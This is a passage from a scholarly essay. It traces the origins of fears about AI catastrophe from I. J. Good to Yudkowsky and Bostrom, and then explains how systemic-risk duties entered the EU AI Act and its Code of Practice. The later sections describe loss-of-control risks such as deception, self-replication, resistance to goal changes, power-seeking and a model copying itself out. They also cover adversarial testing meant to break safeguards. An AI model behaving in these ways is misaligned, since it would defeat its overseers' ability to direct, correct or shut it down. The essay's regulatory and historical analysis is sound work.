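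Pavlidis, in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, replies that rights function within the risk-based system as "legal thresholds and procedural triggers" throughout the life of an AI system. The Act contains both. A listed use can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, so rights form part of the threshold. Plans to use a high-risk system in a public service trigger the assessment under Article 27.

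Pavlidis is right that rights do legal work in the Act, and the GDPR is not purely rights-based either, since it requires extra checks when processing is risky. But a risk threshold protects people only if somebody independent applies it. Under the Act, the developer usually makes the first judgement about whether its own listed system is risky, so the criticism by Leufer, Hidvegi and Zornetta holds. *Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* (2024) also supports that criticism. The article favours human rights as the basis for AI law, but finds that the Act alone does not guarantee the enforcement of some of them, partly because the EU's power to protect rights is disputed. Lewis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They argue that because the Act's legal basis is the internal market, authorities may have to balance every right except privacy against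 the free movement of AI systems.

Neither side in this dispute asked for more attention to catastrophe, although a rights-based law could have provided it. Article 2 of the Charter protects the right to life, which an AI catastrophe would violate on a larger scale than any biased algorithm could. Lewis and colleagues list the 17 rights that the Act names when it explains why some systems are high-risk. The list includes education, consumer protection and intellectual property, but not the right to life. Legislators left protecting life mainly to the Act's rules on health and safety.

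## Where did fear of AI catastrophe come from?

A British mathematician put forward the idea of AI that improves itself almost sixty years before members of the EU's expert group argued over it. The fear of AI catastrophe is not American in origin, and many of the people who developed it were European. Most of them did expect a great deal from technology, so the part of the usual claim that describes them as technological optimists holds up fairly well. The American contribution is mainly the money, the biggest companies and the networks around them.

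### Good's two endings

The mathematician, Irving John Good, had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where Britain broke German codes during the Second World War. Europeans already knew the idea that machines might win. In Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.* (1920), robots wipe out humanity, and Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Good added an account of how it might happen, which he gave in its best-known form in a 1965 paper:

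1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. A machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity is therefore also better than they are at designing machines.
3. It designs a better machine, which designs a better one still.
4. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good had sketched the argument several years before in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture for IBM. He wrote that an intelligence explosion might lead to a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

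Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, was more optimistic. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than one with that of an ordinary baby. He wanted a single machine of this kind, controlled by the United Nations, and guessed that it would arrive in 1978.

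Good's 1965 paper opened with the claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good wrote that this machine would be the last invention people needed to make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the paper often drop this condition. By 1998 Good had lost his optimism. In a short autobiography, he compared humanity to lemmings and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines.

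Even at this early stage, the idea is hard to attribute to one country. Good was British, but much of his audience was American. The 1965 paper grew out of talks in Los Angeles in 1962 and at an American engineering conference in 1963, according to a note in the paper quoted by the blog post *Good 1964*. He moved to Virginia in 1967 and stayed there.

### The Extropians and More's rule

Transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve human beings radically, were the most enthusiastic about Good's idea. Bell and Taillandier's *Cosmos-Politanism* traces modern transhumanism to Britain in the 1920s, where the scientists J.B.S. Haldane and J.D. Bernal combined it with socialism. Over the following decades, its centre moved to the United States, its politics became liberal or libertarian, and transhumanists came to expect computing, as well as biology, to transform people.

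Max More, a British philosopher, took part in this move. As a student in California in 1988, he started the magazine *Extropy* with Tom Bell. The Extropy Institute and an email list followed. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) defined extropy as a measure of things such as intelligence, vitality and growth, and extropianism as the philosophy of increasing it. Many Extropians hoped to replace the state with markets and private contracts, so one would hardly expect them to ask for regulation. *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* puts the email list's membership at only about 100, but it included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who later did more than almost anyone to spread the fear of AI.

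More's rule for risky technologies, *The Proactionary Principle*, came out of this circle in 2005. The text announces nine components and then lists ten:

1. Freedom to innovate is valuable, so whoever proposes a restriction has to justify it.
2. Decision makers rely on science and explicit forecasting methods, and have disinterested experts check the results.
3. They consider every reasonable option, including doing nothing, and count the benefits they would lose by giving up a technology.
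4. They take account of everyone whom the decision may affect.
5. They keep the method as simple as they can.
6. They deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones.
7. They treat technological and natural risks alike.
8. They consider restrictions only if the possible harm is both significantly probable and severe, and they keep the restrictions in proportion to it.
9. They rank threats, putting human "and other intelligent life" before other species, and giving priority to immediate, more certain and irreversible harms.
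10. They arrange to look at the decision again once conditions may have changed.

More also accused supporters of the precautionary principle of neglecting natural dangers, such as hunger and infection, and of overlooking the harm regulation does. He preferred the common law, which makes people pay for the foreseeable harm they cause. He argued that if earlier generations had followed the principle, nobody would have X-rays or chlorinated water.

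How More's rule applies to superintelligence depends on how likely people think disaster is, because the rule's eighth component requires a significant probability of harm. People who accept Good's argument may think disaster is quite likely, in which case the rule permits restrictions, while those who think machines will never match human intelligence would let developers carry on.

But More also assumed that people can learn from their mistakes. He wrote that society should let a thousand flowers bloom, inspect them for infection and weed as necessary. This works for most technologies, but not if the first serious mistake kills everyone. Two members of his email list came to believe that this might be true of AI.

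### How Yudkowsky and Bostrom became afraid

Yudkowsky, a self-taught American, was at first one of the most impatient people in this circle. *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he wrote as a teenager in 1996, called for superhuman intelligence as soon as possible. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to build it. As he later explained, he had assumed that a mind much more intelligent than ours would work out what was right and then do it. He therefore thought that it would be safe without special precautions, and that each day of delay would mean deaths it could have prevented.

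Within a few years Yudkowsky had decided that this was a mistake, though he still expected AI to be as powerful as he had hoped. A machine might understand what people value and still pursue something else, because its ability to reach goals does not determine which goals it has. An extremely capable machine could then kill everyone while pursuing a worthless goal. Yudkowsky urged research into "Friendly AI", and the early institute was essentially an email list with a few futurists and AI researchers on it (Maisonneuve, 2010). He opened a later technical paper on the intelligence explosion by quoting Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

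Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, was less libertarian from the beginning. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make room for people with other politics. His paper "Existential Risks" (2002) gave that name to human extinction and any other event that would permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. Its list of dangers included nuclear war, engineered pathogens and a badly programmed superintelligence. Bostrom thought it would be a mistake to put the total risk below 25 per cent.

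Bell and Taillandier show how far this took Bostrom from More, who ran the email list he belonged to. Bostrom argued that nobody could handle existential risks by trial and error, that markets would not pay to prevent them, and that states would have to cooperate. He even held that the need to prevent human extinction overrides the usual rule against violating another country's sovereignty. On irreversible mistakes, Bostrom was closer to Hans Jonas, who forbade any gamble with humanity's existence, than to More.

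Bostrom still viewed humanity's possible losses as a transhumanist. Under his 2002 definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if people lived on peacefully but could never become posthuman. A European official who wants to protect people alive today has no reason to agree. But extinction would be a catastrophe by anyone's definition, so a government can take that part of his argument seriously without caring about posthumans.

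Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, divides transhumanist hopes into three kinds, based respectively on individual freedom, the market, and everyone's combined interests over the long term. Bostrom's concern with the far future fits the third kind best. Her essay *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* traces transhumanist thinking from utopias to warnings of catastrophe. The 2021 study draws mainly on American sources, so it doesn't rule out similar thinking in Europe.

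### Hope and fear from the same premise

People who loved technology became very afraid of AI because they expected it to become vastly more powerful than humans. That expectation gives grounds for both great hope and great fear, and anyone who doubts it has much less reason for either.

Suppose one person thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will far surpass humans this century, while another puts the chance at 1 per cent. Both think that if it happens, there is an 80 per cent chance of a wonderful outcome and a 20 per cent chance of extinction. Overall, the believer gives a wonderful outcome a 40 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.8) and extinction a 10 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.2). For the doubter, the figures are 0.8 per cent and 0.2 per cent. The believer is fifty times as hopeful and fifty times as worried, though they agree on how well people would cope.

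People who expect AI to transform the world disagree about whether to slow it down. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan compares Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely, with the American investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delay costs lives. Both assume that human minds are nothing special, that the future will soon become very strange and that AI will strongly influence how it turns out. Brennan likens them to Republicans and Democrats, who a medieval peasant would think agree about nearly everything.

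Several people have changed their minds in the way this explanation predicts. Good and Yudkowsky kept their belief in the power of AI but moved from hope towards fear. Geoffrey Hinton, a British-born pioneer of neural networks, began to warn the public in 2023 because he had concluded that machines smarter than people might come much sooner than he had thought. He had previously expected them to take thirty to fifty years or more. The split in the EU's expert group over general AI also fits this explanation.

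The explanation has limits. Even a 0.2 per cent chance of extinction would mean 16 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, so the doubter in the example has little reason to be afraid but good reason to support inexpensive precautions. The explanation also applies mainly to loss of control, since a model doesn't have to surpass its makers to help a terrorist use a pathogen as a weapon.

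### The TESCREAL critique

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres recount the same history to criticise it. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that superhuman intelligence will arrive fairly soon), cosmism (a close relative of extropianism), rationalism (a movement Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning), effective altruism (doing as much good as possible with the available money and time) and longtermism (giving great moral weight to the distant future). According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argue that the drive to build general AI is rooted in Anglo-American eugenics, and that AI companies talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape responsibility for harming marginalised groups.

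There is real evidence for the link with eugenics. Haldane and Bernal both favoured a mixture of eugenics and genetic engineering, and so, to some extent, did the later transhumanists whom Bell and Taillandier discuss. Haldane, however, accused the mainstream eugenicists of his time of using outdated biology to justify inequality. Good wrote in 1962 that if machine intelligence reached a ceiling, the main hope of an explosion in science would be "specially bred men and women". But his argument about machines that design machines does not depend on selective breeding.

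Torres, a former longtermist, also argues in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that AI's boosters and its "doomers" have common origins. Brennan accepts much of this but objects that Torres treats the premises of a conversation as beliefs that everyone in it holds. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

They disagree more seriously over arithmetic. Sirius, in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, an interview with Torres, quotes a calculation of Bostrom's. Assume a 1 per cent chance that the future could contain 10⁵² digital lives. Then reduce the risk of losing that future by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. The expected gain is

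10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

(Bostrom's comparison, a hundred billion times a billion lives, is only 10²⁰, so he seems to have understated his result.) Torres fears that people who reason this way could justify almost any harm to those now alive.

Brennan replies that hardly anybody acts on such calculations. Philosophers usually treat them as paradoxes to solve, and the people who work on AI risk think the danger is likely and close. If AI might kill everyone within thirty years, nobody needs to count 10⁵² future lives to justify working on the risk. Brennan writes in a magazine with ties to effective altruism and is hardly neutral, but the reply is convincing on this point. Torres is still right to worry about a method that lets imaginary populations outweigh real ones, and a fundamental rights lawyer would share that concern.

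Some European critics are equally hostile. Gleiberman, at the University of Antwerp, describes the focus on safety as a strategy in which effective altruists inverted transhumanism's optimism while still promoting the technologies they warned about. Grba (2025), an artist and scholar in Belgrade, writes that speculation about superintelligence fuels corporate rhetoric as well as academic studies of existential danger. Gleiberman's account can explain how people used the fear but not where it came from, since Good had written about extermination in 1959, about half a century before effective altruism existed.

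In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot argues that warnings about AI resemble older prophecies of doom so closely that they are of less interest to policymakers than to students of ancient anxieties. This argument is weak because a danger can be real even if people have long told stories about it, as they did about plagues before they knew about bacteria.

### Europeans who worried about AI

If the fear were simply American, it should be hard to find in Europe. It isn't. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024, and for most of that time it was probably the best-known academic centre for the subject. The European Research Council, an EU body, even funded a project of his on uncertainty and precaution in decisions about catastrophic threats. The main organisations were divided fairly evenly between the two sides of the Atlantic:

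| Organisation | Founded | Home | Founders include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute | 2000 | United States | Eliezer Yudkowsky (United States) |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Oxford | Nick Bostrom (Sweden) |
| DeepMind | 2010 | London | Demis Hassabis (United Kingdom), Shane Legg (New Zealand) |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 2012 | Cambridge | Martin Rees (United Kingdom), Huw Price (Australia), Jaan Tallinn (Estonia) |
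| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | United States | Max Tegmark (Sweden), Jaan Tallinn (Estonia) |
| OpenAI | 2015 | San Francisco | Sam Altman (United States), Elon Musk (born in South Africa) |
| Anthropic | 2021 | San Francisco | Dario and Daniela Amodei (United States) |
| PauseAI | 2023 | Netherlands | Joep Meindertsma (Netherlands) |

Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his Future of Life Institute later lobbied on the AI Act. Tallinn, who sat on the EU's expert group, was also an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, held its first protest in May 2023 outside Microsoft's office in Brussels, while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. In Paris, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) works on risks from advanced AI and in 2025 helped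 organise an international appeal for "red lines" that AI must not cross.

Some of these Europeans also do not fit the description of a technology enthusiast. Rees, an astronomer, published a book in 2003 that gave civilisation only an even chance of surviving the century, with biotechnology among its main concerns. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom wrote one in 2016 about the dangers of several emerging technologies, including AI. Thomas Metzinger, the German philosopher on the EU's expert group, worried about machines that might suffer. They all took the possibility of very powerful technology seriously, as the shared premise requires, but the premise does not require anyone to look forward to that technology.

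Despite this list, only a few scattered people in the current EU member states worried about AI catastrophe before 2021. PauseAI and CeSIA appeared after ChatGPT, so they are not evidence of what Europeans thought when the Commission was drafting the AI Act. Bostrom, Tegmark and More all made their names in the English-speaking world, and Oxford and Cambridge are in a country that has left the EU.

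### Where the money and the labs were

The subject grew from an email list into a profession largely because rich people in California decided to pay for it. Effective altruists had begun by comparing charities that help the poor, and some concluded from Bostrom's work that preventing extinction would do even more good. Bell and Taillandier, citing the field's largest donor, Open Philanthropy, report that more than $300 million has been invested in AI safety since 2015. Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco foundation now called Coefficient Giving, gets its money mainly from a co-founder of Facebook.

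In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues describe what this money supported. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and general AI merged into one community with its own ways of producing knowledge, and they examine four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus group, get career advice from the community, take a job at an AI company and keep reading safety research on the community's forums. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed a great deal more money through his FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved later that year when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community survived.

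Forecasting is one example of how the money shaped the evidence. In December 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended grants of $6.3 million over three years for an institute that studies forecasting. Nobody can observe a future superintelligence, so forecasts are among the few kinds of evidence that people who fear one can offer a government. Ahmed and her colleagues think outsiders need to understand how the community's moral convictions mix with its claims to knowledge before judging those claims. That is sensible, although a forecast can be right whoever paid for it. Much of this work also took place outside universities. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer, describes researchers who built their own intellectual world, leaving behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths.

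The fear also helped create the companies. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Altman was inspired to found OpenAI by the same "doomer" writings that the people now protesting against him had read. The reasoning was that if somebody was going to build a superintelligent machine anyway, it should be somebody careful. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2021, several OpenAI researchers left to start Anthropic for much the same reason. Each new company added to the competition that Good had expected would keep anyone from stopping, so critics have a point when they accuse people worried about AI of helping to build it.

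Where fear of AI catastrophe developed explains more about policy than the nationalities of the people involved. Executives in San Francisco met people at work and at parties who feared AI, while officials in Brussels were much more likely to meet data protection lawyers and manufacturers. London had DeepMind, and Oxford and Cambridge were an hour or so away by train. When the British government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023, it could recruit researchers from both universities. This helps explain why Britain paid attention to catastrophic risk before the EU did, even though Britain had been under the same European rules on precaution until it left.

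Governments have since become important funders too. *A genealogy of AI safety* estimates that public money overtook philanthropy around 2023, two years after the Commission's draft. Funding from the EU and from national institutes in Britain, Canada and elsewhere made the field international, where previously it had one main donor.

Better connections might not have changed that draft much, because Tallinn and Metzinger had sat on the Commission's expert group and still could not persuade enough of its members to take self-improving AI seriously.

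## How did catastrophic risk enter the AI Act?

Catastrophic risk entered the AI Act through rules for general-purpose models, which were not in the Commission's proposal. Legislators first considered such rules to settle which company should be responsible when one builds a product on another's model. They added duties concerning weapons and loss of control in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and a wave of public warnings. The adopted law is therefore less centered on fundamental rights than its reputation suggests. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the developer of a new frontier model for ignoring the risk that people lose control of it, but the rules on CV-sorting software will not apply until December 2027.

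### Who should answer for a general-purpose model?

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, was among the first to object that the 2021 draft barely covered general-purpose models. In comments to the Commission that August, it urged legislators to include AI systems with many possible uses, a category that already included OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The Council's compromise text of November 2021 exempted them instead. But in May 2022 the French government, which was then chairing the Council's meetings, proposed that general-purpose systems should meet some of the requirements for high-risk systems if customers might use them for high-risk purposes. The Council kept this idea in its position of December 2022 and left the Commission to work out the details. Ministers approved the text six days after the release of ChatGPT, too soon for the chatbot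 to have had much influence on it.

Most of the argument in 2022 was about who should be responsible for compliance. Some legislators wanted a model's developer to share the work with the companies that built products on the model. Google and Microsoft wanted the duties to stay with whoever used the model for a high-risk purpose. OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. Neither side's position required a belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute was worried about catastrophe, but its proposal also addressed an ordinary liability problem, which probably made it much easier to accept.

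In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. Twelve members of the European Parliament, including Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, replied with their own letter. They found parts of the pause letter alarmist but shared some of its concerns, and asked the presidents of the United States and the Commission to call a global summit on very powerful AI.

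Parliament adopted its position in June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It wanted developers of all "foundation models", large or small, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The article setting out these duties did not mention weapons or loss of control.

### Von der Leyen quotes the extinction statement

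On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. On 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen read the whole sentence to the European Parliament in her State of the Union speech. She added that AI was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated.

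The head of the Commission thus considered extinction a respectable subject for a major speech seventeen months before the Paris summit. But her proposals were modest. She wanted legislators to finish the AI Act quickly, scientists to form an international panel on AI like the one on climate change, and European start-ups to get access to the EU's supercomputers. She also called the Act a blueprint for the world, although the Commission's own draft had hardly covered the models that worried the signatories. The speech is good evidence of what a European leader could say in 2023, but not of why the law changed, because Parliament had voted for duties on foundation models three months earlier.

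### France, Germany and Italy object

Two months later, France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three most populous countries, nearly got the rules removed. At a negotiating meeting on 10 November 2023, they opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives broke off the talks. In a joint paper, the three governments argued that the EU should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. They favoured "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would publish basic information about each model's abilities and limits. Although they called the codes mandatory, developers would at first face no penalty for breaking them.

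Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with OpenAI, and both had lobbied against the rules. The paper was awkward for France, which had itself proposed duties for general-purpose systems only eighteen months earlier.

In the final negotiations, which began on 6 December, Parliament and the Council settled the rules on general-purpose models fairly early and spent much of the remaining time on police use of facial recognition. Developers of all general-purpose models would have to document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law, but only developers of the most capable models would have to address systemic risk. These duties were binding. Codes remained as one way of showing compliance, and the Commission could enforce the duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is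 higher.

Spain, which chaired the Council that autumn, had already suggested in October that the most capable models face stricter duties. The proposal pleased governments that wanted fewer rules, because it spared most developers. It also focused the risk duties more on extreme dangers than Parliament's version had, because those dangers set the most capable models apart.

### What the Act means by systemic risk

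The definition in Article 3(65), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, has three parts:

1. The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models can do.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU's market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
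3. It can spread at scale "across the value chain", for example through all the products that other companies build on the model.

An AI-assisted pandemic would clearly qualify as a systemic risk, although the phrase "significant impact on the Union market" describes it awkwardly because the Act's legal basis is the internal market. The definition also makes systemic risk relative to the state of the art. A model that can help a novice grow a dangerous virus may stop counting as one of the most advanced when competitors release better ones, even though it is still just as dangerous. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) offers the partial justification that society may adapt to increasingly advanced models. Adaptation is plausible for fake images, which people can learn to distrust, but less plausible for viruses.

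Recital 110 of the AI Act lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and the ways in which models can make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also lists cyberattacks, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. Self-improving AI, which had been reduced to a footnote in the expert group's 2019 guidelines, thus returned in a recognisable form. The recital does not mention extinction, and the largest disaster it describes is a chain reaction that affects "up to an entire city", an entire field of activity or an entire community.

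Legislators took most of this list from elsewhere, and the recital attributes it to "international approaches". The phrase about control comes from the declaration that governments signed at the British summit in November 2023. The items on weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication closely follow a code of conduct that the G7 countries had published two days before the summit, which drew on promises that seven American companies made at the White House that July. The EU therefore took much of its legal language on catastrophic risk from Britain and the United States. A recital does not create duties, but it guides the interpretation of the articles that do.

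Article 55 contains the duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the text with definitions added, the developer of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
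- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

### Counting to 10²⁵

Legislators also had to decide which models these duties apply to. Sorting models by intended purpose had failed, and a model's capabilities are hard to know before training. Article 51 therefore starts with the amount of computation used in training, which developers can estimate in advance. If that amount exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers), the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.

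A rule of thumb gives the approximate figure for a language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in its training text. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the training software works out how to correct the parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, this gives

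6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.7 × 10¹³) = 1.02 × 10²⁵,

which is just over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the same model would come to 0.96 × 10²⁵ and fall just under it. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and then only that fraction counts. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time would need only about 5.1 × 10²⁴ operations for 17 trillion tokens, so a model ten times as large can stay well below the line.

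The developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. Because companies book computing power long in advance, the Office may hear about a model before training has finished. The developer can then argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A lower threshold of 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the one for systemic risk, helps determine which models count as general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

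In 2026 training computation still separates frontier models from small ones, but it is a poor way to rank large models by capability. Developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same computation. A model can also do better if it works longer on each answer, and the threshold does not count that work. If improved methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, a capability that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take about 7 × 10²³ in 2026, less than a tenth of the threshold. A model as capable as the one that worried legislators in 2023 could then escape the presumption.

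The threshold can also catch too many models. When the Commission explained it in 2024, only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice wrote that they had expected the duties to apply to 5 to 15 developers. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ within a few years, most presumably well behind the frontier.

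Legislators expected the threshold to need updating. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* describes it as an initial threshold, which the Commission should adjust as algorithms and hardware improve and supplement with measures of capability. Yet the European Commission's *Article 51* shows that the figure was still 10²⁵ in the version of the law dated 27 July 2026. The threshold remains useful as an early warning, provided that officials then examine what the model can do.

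### What a developer promises under the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks but does not explain how. Independent experts appointed by the Commission spent nine months working that out for the Code's safety and security chapter. Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired separate working groups. As a member of Parliament in 2016, Schaake had proposed deleting the recital about the survival of the species.

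Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories must always examine four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model makes attacks or accidents much easier to cause or much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on power or water supplies.
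- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision makers.

The drafters listed deception, self-replication, self-improvement, resistance to changes in a model's goals and "power-seeking behaviour" as possible causes of loss of control. Most of these concerns were familiar from the earlier work of I. J. Good and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

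The 2021 draft would have asked almost nothing of a company whose general-purpose model could advise a novice on growing a dangerous virus. A company that signs the chapter has to do far more:

1. It writes a safety framework that divides each of the four risks into tiers, defined by capabilities it can measure. One tier might begin where the model can guide a novice through every stage of growing the virus. The framework also describes the safeguards for each tier.
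2. It works out scenarios in which the model could do harm, and considers other systemic risks besides the four.
3. It tests the model. It might set it virology exams, try to break its safeguards, or compare how novices perform with and without its help. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, in numbers or in words.
4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case the tests underrate the model. If the risk is too high, the company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.
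5. It guards the model against theft by insiders and by outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and €1 million to spend. The drafters' definition of an insider threat includes an AI model that copies itself out.
6. It sends the AI Office a report that justifies the release, normally by the day the model goes on sale, and updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models unless little has changed.

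The deadlines for a first report on a serious incident depend on what happened:

| Incident involving the model | Deadline after the company learns of the model's role |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

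When the Commission drafted the Act, the idea of an AI system copying itself onto computers its developers do not own was hypothetical, but by 2025 there was a deadline for reporting such an incident.

The chapter's main weakness is that it does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Each company sets and justifies its own criteria, so two companies could test equally dangerous models, reach opposite decisions and both keep their commitments. Critics of the high-risk rules object to a similar trust in manufacturers. But signing the Code does not conclusively prove compliance, and the AI Office can disagree with a company's judgement if it has staff able to do so. The chairs doubted that it had enough such staff. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people and complained that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier.

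The chapter also narrows the gap that product safety law leaves before a product goes on sale, by requiring signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, including its development. But the Act still excludes research models. On a literal reading, a company that kept its most capable model for its own research and never sold it would escape these duties.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that do not sign must still fulfill the duties in Article 55 and convince the Commission that they do so by other means.

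### Rights become the secondary risk

Rights advocates protested that the Code's drafters had put catastrophic risk first, the reverse of the usual complaint about the AI Act. The early drafts distinguished risks that every signatory must assess from "additional" risks. The third draft, of March 2025, made the additional risks optional, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that this reduced protection against child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and violations of fundamental rights to voluntary measures in an appendix.

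The critics had two legal arguments. The first was that recital 110 names bias and threats to privacy, so legislators must have thought these could be systemic risks. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) blames the omission on a narrow reading of the Act, in which a risk counts only if advanced capabilities cause it. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), sent to the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, makes the second argument, that the drafters confused the question of which models need extra rules with the question of which risks developers should assess. On this argument, the Act uses capabilities to choose the models, but developers should then assess all the systemic risks that those models pose to society, including those that come from the models' reach.

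The Code's chairs defended the narrow reading in their final statement. They wrote that, at its core, the definition requires a risk to be specific to capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models. A small, old model can discriminate against women just as a frontier model can, so on this view ordinary bias belongs under other parts of the law. The chairs also mentioned difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, but did not directly answer the complaint about rights. Tech Policy Press reports a more practical motive from a workshop on the Code, where a participant spoke of reducing the demands on companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation.

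The final version partly addressed the critics' objections. When signatories look for systemic risks beyond the four, they must consider five types of risk. One is risks to fundamental rights, with examples including non-discrimination, privacy and intimate images. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies are expected to identify such risks but must always assess the four. A company can therefore consider discrimination, conclude that it is not a systemic risk of its model, and take no further action on it.

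The drafters have the better argument about the definition, which begins with the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities". But recital 110 mentions bias, which would be pointless if bias could never meet that test. Bias could plausibly meet it when thousands of employers rely on the same frontier model and the model rejects the same applicants everywhere. A rule that made companies test for that kind of harm would have been consistent with both the definition and the recital.

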